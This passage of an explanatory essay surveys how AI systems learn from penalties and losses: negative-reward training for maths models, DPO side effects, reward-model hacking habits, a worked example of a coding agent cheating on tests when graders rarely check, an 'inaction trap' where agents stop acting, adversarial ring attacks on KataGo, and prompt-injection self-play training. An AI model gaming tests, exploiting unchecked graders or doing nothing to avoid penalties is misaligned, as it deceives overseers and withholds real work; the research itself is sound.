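| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 (sampled, wrong) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| 102 (correct) | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 |
| 112 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| 107 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

The correct answer gained the most, but only because it was already the model's second most likely answer. If the model had assigned a probability of 0.30 to 112 and 0.15 to 102, the same update would have raised the probability of 112 more than that of 102. A correct answer with almost no probability gains almost nothing.

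A negative reward pushes the sampled answer down by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that answer. A wrong answer at 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01, so each penalty has the least effect on the mistakes the model is surest of. Pretraining, by contrast, pushes a wrong word at 0.99 down by 0.99.

The factor 1 − *p* can be useful, because most tokens in a wrong solution are ordinary grammar and notation, which the model should keep. But the factor is the same for a rule of grammar and a misconception that the model holds with equal confidence.

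### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from such penalties alone. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with the known ones, giving +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. One version of each model learned only from its correct solutions, and another only from its wrong ones. The researchers compared these versions with models trained by two standard methods that learn from both. *PPO* trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while *GRPO* scores each solution against the average of the other solutions to the same problem.

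They measured the results with *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a certain problem in 10% of attempts, its chance of solving it is 10% with one attempt, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Pass@1 therefore shows how reliable the model is, and Pass@256 how many problems it can solve at all. To reduce noise, Zhu and colleagues drew *n* solutions per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged this estimate over problems:

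$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave these percentages on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
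| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with penalties alone produced most of the gain in reliability without reducing the range of problems the model could solve. Training with rewards alone also made the model more reliable, but it then failed on some problems that the untrained model could solve given enough attempts. Qwen3-4B reached 94.0 at Pass@1 on MATH when trained only on wrong solutions, compared with 93.9 for GRPO, while training only on correct solutions did not improve the model.

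The difference between the two halves of the signal is odd, because on paper they pursue the same goal. Every solution is either right or wrong, so

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{right})$$

and the weight change that lowers the first fastest is the one that raises the second fastest. Averaged over everything the model might write, the two gradients are identical. The results must differ because of how training estimates and applies the gradient. It sees eight solutions per problem and takes several steps on each batch. Rewarding the one correct solution that happened to come up lowers all the others, including other correct ones, and makes the same solution likelier to come up again. Penalising a wrong solution spreads the gain over the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues found matching evidence in the models' *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, which collapsed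 under rewards alone and stayed near its original level under penalties alone. When they kept both signals but cut the rewards to a tenth of their weight, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.6 at Pass@1 on MATH and 96.7 at Pass@256.

The researchers think penalties refine what the model already knows rather than introduce new behaviour. The unchanged Pass@256 score of 96.9 supports this, as does the result for Qwen3-4B. That model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, which the researchers trained. The untrained model already scored 94.5 in thinking mode, so the penalties mostly gave one mode an ability that the other already had. The rise on AIME from 46.7 to 53.3 is only weak evidence against this interpretation, because it amounts to two of the competition's 30 problems.

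Both models came from one family with strong mathematical training, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models of that kind. Training on "wrong answers only" still required an answer key so that the program could identify the mistakes.

### When good answers fall as well

In these experiments every token of a wrong solution received the same reward of −1. If a solution contains nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth, the update pushes down all ten. Over many samples this largely corrects itself, as long as the samples come from the current model. The average push on a step's score is then proportional to

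$$p \times (\text{average reward of solutions with this step} - \text{average reward of all solutions})$$

A sound step leads to a wrong answer less often than its alternatives do, so its probability rises on average, even though some updates lower it.

This protection disappears when training uses a fixed collection of answers. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the loss falls as the gap between their log-probabilities widens. The loss can therefore fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if the preferred answer's log-probability drops from −10 to −12 while the rejected answer's drops from −11 to −20, the gap grows from 1 to 8 and the loss falls, but the model is now about seven times less likely to give the preferred answer.

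Noam Razin and colleagues named this effect *likelihood displacement* in 2024. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The overlap formula from the first section suggests why. "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing and depend on much the same weights, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers the probability of "No", and the lost probability goes to an answer that shares less with either. Razin and colleagues also found that training a model to prefer refusals of harmful requests could make it refuse less often, so penalizing one answer had made a worse one more likely.

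Close pairs are risky in this way, but they may also be the most informative. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write well-organised solutions that end in a wrong answer, then using these as the rejected halves of DPO pairs. The paper compares them with ordinary mistakes sampled from a model, on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Training with the ordinary mistakes lowered the three models' average scores over seven benchmarks by 0.7, 4.4 and 0.6 points, while training with the plausible ones raised them by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. (The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which the scores don't support, and the printed averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.) The gains are too small to be strong evidence. The losses show more clearly that marking answers as wrong can damage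 a model when the answers are badly chosen.

A different experiment suggests that much of a rejected solution may be worth keeping. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to imitate solutions marked wrong. This makes those solutions more likely, the opposite of what a penalty does. Across five models trained on mathematics, imitating solutions marked wrong led to scores on general reasoning tests an average of 12 points higher than imitating correct ones did, but to lower mathematics scores for three of the five. Tian and colleagues credit the variety of the mistakes and the sound steps in many of the solutions.

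But a language model that sorted the mathematical mistakes attributed 71% of them to the evaluation system, a category that covers wrong answer keys and answers that the grading program misread. Many of those solutions may have been correct. In a second set, built from general-knowledge questions, only 23% fell into that category, and the advantage of wrong solutions outside their own subject shrank to between one and two points. The two sets differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether unreliable labels explain the difference. Still, the largest effect comes from the data with the least reliable labels, and a penalty applied to that data would have made many correct solutions less likely.

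### Why rare failures are slow to disappear

Even a well-aimed penalty weakens as it succeeds, and a small calculation shows how fast. Let a model choose between a bad action with reward −1 and an alternative with reward 0. Let *p* be the probability of the bad action and *z* its score minus the alternative's, so that *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The expected reward is −*p*. Gradient ascent on *z* gives

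$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\eta\,p(1-p)$$

and since *p* changes by *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit of *z*,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of *p* arises because training can penalise the action only when the model takes it. The other arises because a given change in score moves a small probability less than a middling one. For small *p* the factor (1 − *p*)² is close to 1, and the solution is approximately

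$$p \approx \frac{1}{\eta t + 1/p_0}$$

where *p*₀ is the starting probability. Going from 10% to 1% takes 90/η units of training time. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes 900/η, ten times as long, and the next factor of ten takes 9,000/η. (Without the approximation the first two figures are about 95 and 905.) At no point does *p* reach zero.

Learning slows as the bad action becomes rarer because fewer samples contain it. When the action has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight samples contains it with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The other 99.2% of groups contain no example to penalise. Yet a model that performs a million tasks at that rate will take the bad action about a thousand times.

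The exact rate depends on how training scales the rewards. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if one sample in a group of eight fails, its advantage is −2.6 instead of −1. In very large groups, this division means that each tenfold drop in the failure rate takes only about three times as long as the one before, instead of ten times. With groups of eight and a failure rate far below one in eight, nearly every group has no failure and produces no update, so each tenfold drop again takes ten times as long as the one before, although training is still faster than it would be without the division.

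Real models also differ from the example in ways that can make penalties more or less effective. Penalties for related behaviour may make a rare action less likely, because the behaviour and the action share weights. Some training programs include a term that holds the model near its starting point, so the probability of a penalized action stops falling before it reaches zero.

The example also shows how little a very low probability may protect against pressure. Moving *p* from 10% to 0.1% changes *z* from −2.2 to −6.9. A new situation that adds 6.9 to the score makes the bad action as likely as the alternative. (What survives inside the model when an output becomes this rare is a separate question.)

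### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked a list of penalised habits over a training run. They trained a 35-billion-weight model to write replies as a counsellor and, separately, short stories. The main reward came from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's preferences. When trained on this reward alone, the writing model developed habits that raised its score without improving the writing. About 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

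The method adds penalties as such habits appear. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and may describe one new habit to penalise. A third model checks every answer against the current list, and each habit it finds lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. The program drops a penalty from the list when no answer in a training step triggers it.

The most common habits in counselling, such as asking several questions at once or opening with filler, became much less frequent but continued at low rates until training ended. Some rarer ones vanished within a few steps. The decay equation predicts the slow tail but not the quick disappearances, since it predicts that rare actions decline more slowly than common ones. Some rare habits may only have seemed to vanish, because each step produced 512 answers, and a habit with a frequency of 0.1% is absent from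 about 60% of batches that size. The common habits may also have persisted because the reward model scored them highly. If a habit raises the score by 0.7 in some conversation, it still increases the total reward there after a penalty of 0.5.

Penalising some habits did little to prevent others. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" kept growing just as it did without penalties, until a penalty targeted that habit. The method did improve the writing, though. On an independent test of counselling, scored from 1 to 6, the model finished at 3.84, against 3.39 for training on the reward model alone, and two other language models used as judges also rated it higher. Most of the researchers work at Sword Health, a company, and the counselling data and reward model are private, so others cannot repeat that half of the study.

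### The price of a penalty

To a policy that maximises expected reward, a penalty is a price. Suppose the coding agent from the first section passes its tests 30% of the time by honest work and 50% of the time by cheating. With a reward of 1 for passing, cheating adds 0.2. If the grader catches 10% of the cheating and imposes a penalty *F*, while the agent keeps its reward for passing, cheating changes the expected reward by

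$$0.2 - 0.1F$$

The penalty deters cheating only if *F* is more than 2. With a smaller penalty, further training makes the agent cheat more, even though training on each case the grader catches makes cheating less likely.

A penalty that deters cheating on average can fail on particular tasks. When a task has no honest solution and cheating always passes, cheating adds 1 to the reward, so *F* must exceed 10 to deter it. An agent trained with *F* = 3 would gain by cheating on these tasks, where the pressure to cheat is greatest. Uneven detection causes a similar problem. A grader that checks everything in one project out of ten and nothing in the others still catches 10% of cheating overall. If the agent can tell the projects apart, no value of *F* deters it in the nine unchecked ones. The most rewarding policy then follows the third lesson from the first section, "do not delete tests where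 a grader looks".

A larger penalty can also discourage honest work. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of honest work and the penalty *F* is 20, honest work brings an expected penalty of 0.4 and a reward of only 0.3, so the best policy is to do nothing.

Li and Shi (2026) call this the *inaction trap* in *RLVP* and produced it in an experiment. They trained a 30-billion-weight model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and penalised every step that Lean rejected. When they gave no reward for finishing a proof, success fell to about zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. Zhu and colleagues also trained with penalties alone and saw no collapse. Their grader marked whole solutions and counted any without a correct answer as wrong, so giving no answer would have been penalised as much as a mistake.

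Li and Shi recommend combining a penalty for forbidden actions with a reward for the result. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing computer commands, a model with 4 billion weights committed 3.71 harmful actions per task after training on results alone. With the combined signal, it committed 0.66 and issued about three times as many useful commands. The full method also includes small rewards for acting correctly and a few demonstrations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The model solved only about a tenth of the tasks under either method, so it is unclear whether the restraint would last in an agent for which harmful shortcuts often worked. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents of this kind. A coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction.

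The choice of rule mattered as much as the size of the penalty. In simulated airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before acting led the model to stop taking risky actions altogether, and its performance collapsed within a few rounds. Rules drawn from the airline's procedures prevented the collapse but on average worked no better than rewarding results alone.

An experiment by Li and Shi shows a limit that follows from the first update in this section. Their agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when instructed to. Every method based on rewards and penalties alone failed completely, because penalties redistributed probability among actions the model already tried, and reading the access file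 was not one of them. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on all the held-out cases.

### Whether prohibitions accumulate

A broader argument, in its strongest form, is that penalties train models better in principle because errors are easier to define than good answers. On this view, what makes an answer good depends on who asks, why, and what they already know, and these considerations interact in ways that no set of comparisons can capture. People who compare answers also tend to favour the ones that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices learns to flatter. It is easier to determine whether a statement is false or a reply contains instructions for making malware. Each prohibition can therefore be checked separately, and each permanently rules out some answers. The conclusion is that with enough prohibitions, few answers remain, and a well-trained model can be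 trusted to choose among them.

Cheng (2026) makes this case in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, drawing on Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of confirmations could prove. He writes that "adding a new prohibition never re-opens a previously closed region". He offers no experiments, but cites Zhu and colleagues' results as support. He grants that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define through prohibitions.

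The claim is correct as a statement about sets. If *S* is the set of answers that break no rule so far and *C* is the set that satisfies a new rule, the answers that remain are those in both *S* and *C*, so a new rule can never add an answer. An external filter that blocked every forbidden answer would behave this way.

It is less certain that the remaining answers are good. An empty reply contains no malware, false statements or private data, so it violates no prohibition on these. The collapsed theorem prover had found the equivalent of an empty reply. Cheng's concession about helpfulness covers this case, but it means that something other than prohibitions has to keep the model doing its task.

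Cheng's appeal to Zhu and colleagues is weak. Cheng explains their result by saying that errors are limited in number and correct responses are not, but in their experiments each problem had one correct answer and unlimited wrong ones. Because every solution is either right or wrong, penalising wrong solutions and rewarding right ones have the same expected gradient. The advantage of penalties in those experiments came from how the training procedure samples solutions and updates the model, which has nothing to do with the logic of refutation.

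A penalty never removes an answer from the set a model can give, because softmax gives every answer some probability. It only lowers the answer's score, and later updates to the same weights can raise it again. Suppose earlier penalties have reduced one bad habit to 2%, and training now penalises a second habit that has 60%. The first habit is an alternative to the second, so its score rises along with those of the other alternatives. If the second habit disappeared and everything else kept its proportions, the first would rise to 5%. The real rise would be smaller, because the update favours more likely alternatives. An active penalty on the first habit would counter this rise, but only when the model showed that habit.

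Baldo and colleagues saw a habit return during their story-writing run. The program added a penalty for padding stories at step 25, later dropped it because no answer triggered it, and had to restore it at step 45. They also tested whether a list of errors could be completed. They added to the reward model's training data about 15,000 pairs that marked the known habits as bad, then retrained the policy on the new reward. The policy again raised its score while its counselling got worse, mostly through habits that had not appeared before.

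Cheng can fairly reply that these were faults of style. His argument requires rules with a clear yes or no, and beginning a reply with "Okay" is harmless once but tiresome in every conversation. The padding also returned only after the penalty had ended, whereas he imagines prohibitions that stay in force. Li and Shi, whose rules were checkable, report that they could phase out the penalties once the agent complied. But some clear rules also depend on context, as "do not delete tests" does when a test is obsolete. The runs were also short, at 200 steps for the stories. Researchers have trained Go programs against one known attack after another, which provides a longer test of whether old defences hold as new ones are added.

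## What a game-playing system learns from losing

Go is a good test of whether defences accumulate. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so no grader can misjudge the result. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a public Go program that plays far better than any human, learned through *self-play*, training on games against copies of itself.

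### From a lost game to a training target

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and gives two main outputs. Its *policy head* assigns a probability to each possible next move, and its *value head* estimates *v*, the probability that the player about to move will win. When a self-play game ends, the training program labels every position in it with the result. As in pretraining, the push on the score equals the gap between the prediction and the result. If the network gave a player a 0.95 chance of winning from a position and that player lost, the push is 0.95. Training on losses therefore corrects the network most where it was most confidently wrong, unlike training with a negative reward.

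Labeling every position with the game's final result is crude. If a player leads for 150 moves and then blunders and loses, all 150 good positions are labeled "lost." The system can distinguish the blunder from the good play before it only by averaging over many games.

The policy head learns from the result indirectly, through *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations, one *visit* at a time. A visit follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network rates that position, and the program uses the rating to update its estimate for every move along the path. In the standard version, each step of a visit follows the move *a* with the highest value of

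$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average rating found so far after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the policy head's probability for that move, *n*(*a*) is its number of visits, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term sends some visits to moves that the search has visited less often. A lost game changes the network's ratings, the new ratings redirect later searches, and training then pulls the policy head toward the choices those searches make.

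Self-play training can misjudge a position when the system rarely finds the winning reply. As a hypothetical example, suppose a certain formation always loses against correct play, but KataGo's copies find the winning reply only 2% of the time. The player with the formation then wins 98% of those self-play games. Training matches that frequency, as it did with the false capital of Australia in pretraining, and the formation's rating settles at 0.98. This rating accurately predicts self-play results but is badly wrong for games against any opponent who knows the reply.

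### The weakness that self-play missed

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such a formation by training an opponent solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's weights and had the opponent play against it. The opponent learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked that trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained again.

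The next opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a connected ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late. Researchers call this the *cyclic attack*, after the shape of the ring.

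KataGo beats professionals but loses to an opponent that is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. Human experts have copied this opponent's method and used it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs. KataGo's high rank against ordinary players therefore did not guarantee that it would beat a weak one.

The relevant measure is *exploitability*, or how much the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed policy π:

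$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - u^*$$

In this formula, *u*(π′, π) is the average score of an opponent π′ against π, and *u*\* is the best score any opponent could get against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, *u*\* is 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper gains 0.4 and loses 0.3. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, but training a new opponent against a frozen policy gives a lower bound on it, and this method also works outside games.

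In theory, idealised forms of self-play reach zero exploitability, but *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) explains that the simplest practical form may not. When two players each adjust their strategy to do better against the other's current one, a player who favours rock drives the other toward paper, which drives the first toward scissors, and so on. Their average play over time approaches the equilibrium, but their latest strategies keep circling it. Each loss produces a sensible correction, yet the final network, which developers keep, remains exploitable.

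One remedy pulls the policy toward a reference made from its own past versions. Savcı compared a running average of those versions with a snapshot replaced at intervals, then froze the resulting policies and trained new opponents against them. At conventional settings, none of the 40 runs with the running average collapsed into an easily exploited policy, compared with 10 of 40 with the snapshot. Over the full range of settings, the two methods' collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable. The running average helped only in games where plain self-play cycled. Savcı, an independent researcher, worked with far smaller systems than KataGo.

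### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three ways to protect a Go program and trained new opponents against each. KataGo's developers had already begun using the simplest in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides of these positions and learned from the results.

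This cut the old opponent's win rate to 0%. In the main result, however, retraining that opponent against a defended network brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence. The retrained opponent won with a slight variant of the same strategy.

Another retrained opponent beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. A separate attack, which didn't use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped KataGo from taking anything back. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under that rule and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

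In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training games. The ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the stone-giving attack won none of 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent against the May 2024 network. It built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. (KataGo's developers began releasing a bigger network that month, which these experiments did not cover.)

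Tseng and colleagues tested a defence called *iterated adversarial training*. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. Games against the attacker made up 18% of the defender's games, and the rest were self-play. The researchers then tested whether the ninth defender could withstand a final attack.

The last attacker in the series won 42% of its games even when the defender used 65,536 visits per move. A new attacker won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 visits per move. It had never played the eight earlier defenders and used less than 5% of the defender's compute.

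That percentage understates how much computing the attack took relative to the defense. The defender's total of about 28,300 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics chip) includes some 21,700 that KataGo had used before the hardening began. The hardening itself took about 6,600 GPU-days, nearly all of them used to train attackers. The new attacker took 1,401, about a fifth as much, so finding a new weakness still took much less computing than fixing the known ones.

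The remaining defence replaced the type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which processes the board by combining information from neighbouring points, layer after layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. So Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players with enough search, and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained opponent beat it 78% of the time, while the original opponent, which had never trained against a transformer, beat it 2.5% of the time.

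These are the attackers' results against each defender:

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Stone-giving attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
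| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
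| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

### What the defenders did learn

With at least 16 visits per move, each defender in the nine-round series usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. This supports part of Cheng's claim that prohibitions accumulate, but Tseng and colleagues point to KataGo's sliding window of recent training games as the reason. The defenders' window was unintentionally large enough to keep the games from every earlier round. Each new defender was therefore still practising against the old attacks, much as the active penalties in the story-writing experiment kept known habits down. Removing the old games from the window would show whether the defences last without practice.

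Training the defender also took only 282 GPU-days over all nine rounds, about one eighteenth of what the attackers needed. But known attacks still sometimes worked. In the last round, the defender's win rate against the attacker in training games stayed around 97% no matter how long training continued, even though the attacker played a weak and repetitive strategy.

More search also helped, in some cases a great deal. The new attacker that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, probably because the deeper search reached the capture in time. Once a line of play removes the ring from the board, even a network that misjudges rings can rate the position as bad. But extra search reduced the last attacker's win rate much less, although that attacker had never trained against a defender using more than 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also compared each defender with copies of itself at a fixed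 level of search. Defenders needed more additional search to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome an equally strong ordinary player.

KataGo's earlier practice with ring attacks may have helped it learn to counter a newer one. When its developers added positions from the newer attack to its training, that attack's win rate fell faster than the original attack's had after the first patch. But the newer attack was also narrower, building almost the same shape every time, so KataGo may have had less to learn.

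The hardened network was also weaker in general play. At 4,096 visits per move on each side, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the ninth-round defender.

### Why the defence did not spread

By the criteria in the first section, these defenders learned a limit that holds in the penalised cases but fails in new cases of nearly the same kind. Tseng and colleagues say the differences between the rings are subtle to a human player, who can defend against all of them in the same way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, KataGo's developer also says that the new attack on the ninth defender and the attack on the transformer are both still cyclic attacks, and he doubts that the particular variant matters much.

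One explanation is that KataGo trained against too narrow a range of opponents. In self-play it plays only against its own style, and each round of the series added one attacker with one preferred style. The network may have learned to beat only those styles because training required nothing more. The vision transformer result is consistent with this, since that program was trained the same way as KataGo but used a different type of network.

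Another explanation is that the network lacks a concept that human players have. Tseng and colleagues argue that it fails to represent cyclic shapes as a general feature, even after many games whose result depended on them. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, which is evidence that distance across the board is not the only problem. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would form the concept.

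A more hopeful possibility is that the defenders trained on too few examples. Defending against each fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might leave no new ones to find. The compute used in the nine attack rounds doesn't show whether new attacks were getting harder to find, because it rose and fell (238 GPU-days in the first round, 1,195 in the fourth, 308 in the eighth and 1,005 in the ninth) and the researchers used different stopping points.

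These explanations overlap, because a narrow range of opponents could be the reason a concept never formed, but experiments could separate them. To test the effect of variety, researchers could train one defender on 50,000 games against a single attacker and another on 1,000 games against each of 50 attackers. If the second defender did much better against a newly trained attacker, the main problem would be too little variety among opponents. If both defenders improved steadily with more games, the problem would be too few examples.

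Researchers would need to look inside the network to test for the missing concept. They could take positions in which the ring of stones is equally close to capture, vary the stones inside it, and check whether one internal state tracks the danger in all of them. They would also need to alter that state and see whether the network's rating of the position and choice of move changed. A network that had formed the concept should respond the same way to every variant, including shapes that never appeared in training.

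The contest favours the attacker, but that doesn't explain why the defender loses to the trick in the first place, when an amateur could take over and avoid it almost every time without any further training. The defender's weights are frozen, while the attacker trains for months and can look up the defender's likely reply in any position. A human who lost to the same trick twice would change tactics before the third game. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update during use as a possible next step.

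A system can also lose for reasons that no amount of learning would remove. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied self-play in small games where an adversary deletes some of the learner's legal actions. In a simplified poker game with 5,531 distinct situations for the learner, the average result per hand was −0.09 with all actions available, −0.63 with random deletions, and −3.00 when the adversary had learned which actions to delete. In a smaller version, the learner did not recover with continued training under the deletions.

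This may not be a failure to learn from losing, because removing the useful actions also lowers the best possible result. A test on a small grid, where the learner had to reach a goal without being caught, supports that reading. Deleting "up" everywhere did no harm, because the learner found other routes. Deleting the most valuable action in each position lowered its average score from +0.70 to −0.58. Kujur is an independent researcher, and the games are far smaller than Go, but they show why a losing streak alone is poor evidence about learning. KataGo's losses to the ring attack are better evidence, because for much of the game KataGo had a move that would have saved it.

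### Language models that train against an attacker

OpenAI has used self-play to protect language models from *prompt injection*, in which text planted in material a model reads, such as an email or web page, leads it to act against the instructions of its user or developer. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model together with a varied group of defenders. Defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so doing nothing earned no reward. This avoids the inaction trap that Li and Shi found.

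OpenAI then used this attacker, GPT-Red, to produce training cases for its GPT-5.6 model. To test whether the training generalized, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of coding agents. GPT-5.6's success rate rose above 50% on all these held-out tests and reached 89% on the best one. It also resisted every attack in a separate collection written by people, according to results in which a human check had corrected one grading error.

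GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in a hard category of direct attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red's training can't explain the whole improvement. According to OpenAI's post on the same work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and has lost none of its ordinary capabilities. All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

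In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller defender against attackers with fixed weights in some runs and against attackers that kept learning in others. The defender that did best on held-out attacks had trained against the learning attackers, so at least in this setting, some of what it learned from stronger, changing opponents carried over to new attacks.

The held-out coding results show broader generalisation than anything in the Go experiments, where even a different ring could defeat the defence. A language model may have an advantage because its pretraining text contains many descriptions of deception and of who has the authority to give instructions. In published examples, GPT-5.6 identifies the planted text as an injection in its written reasoning and returns to the user's task. That would fit the missing-concept explanation for KataGo, although nobody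 has shown that knowledge from pretraining made GPT-5.6's training generalise.

The Go results also give reason for caution about the lowest failure rates, because a model that resists existing attackers may still be vulnerable to one trained against it. In one held-out exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing the responses, but it had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Similarly, one earlier attacker won just 3% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, and another won none. The network lost most of its games only after researchers trained an opponent specifically against it.

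## What a model learns from forecasts that turn out wrong

KataGo's value head outputs a probability of winning, and each finished game shows how far off that probability was. The usual reinforcement learning for language models provides less information because the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, not on how confident it sounds. "Certainly 1912" and "possibly 1912" earn the same reward.

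If a right answer is rewarded with 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" with 0, then an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Pretraining leaves a model with errors about rarely stated facts, and this reward encourages the model to state those errors confidently.

Instructions do little to change this. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The prompts allowed abstention and stated that a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that answers everything and gets 10%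 wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answers scores 0.

### Scoring a stated probability

A remedy is to have the model state its confidence *q* and to score that number as well. A *scoring rule* turns the stated confidence and the outcome into a penalty. The rule is *proper* if the expected penalty is lowest when *q* equals the true probability *p*. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected value is

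$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*.

Some rules that look sensible are not proper. For example, the plain gap between *q* and *c* has an expected value of *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, this equals 0.6 − 0.2*q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so training on the plain gap would teach the model to claim certainty. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is proper.

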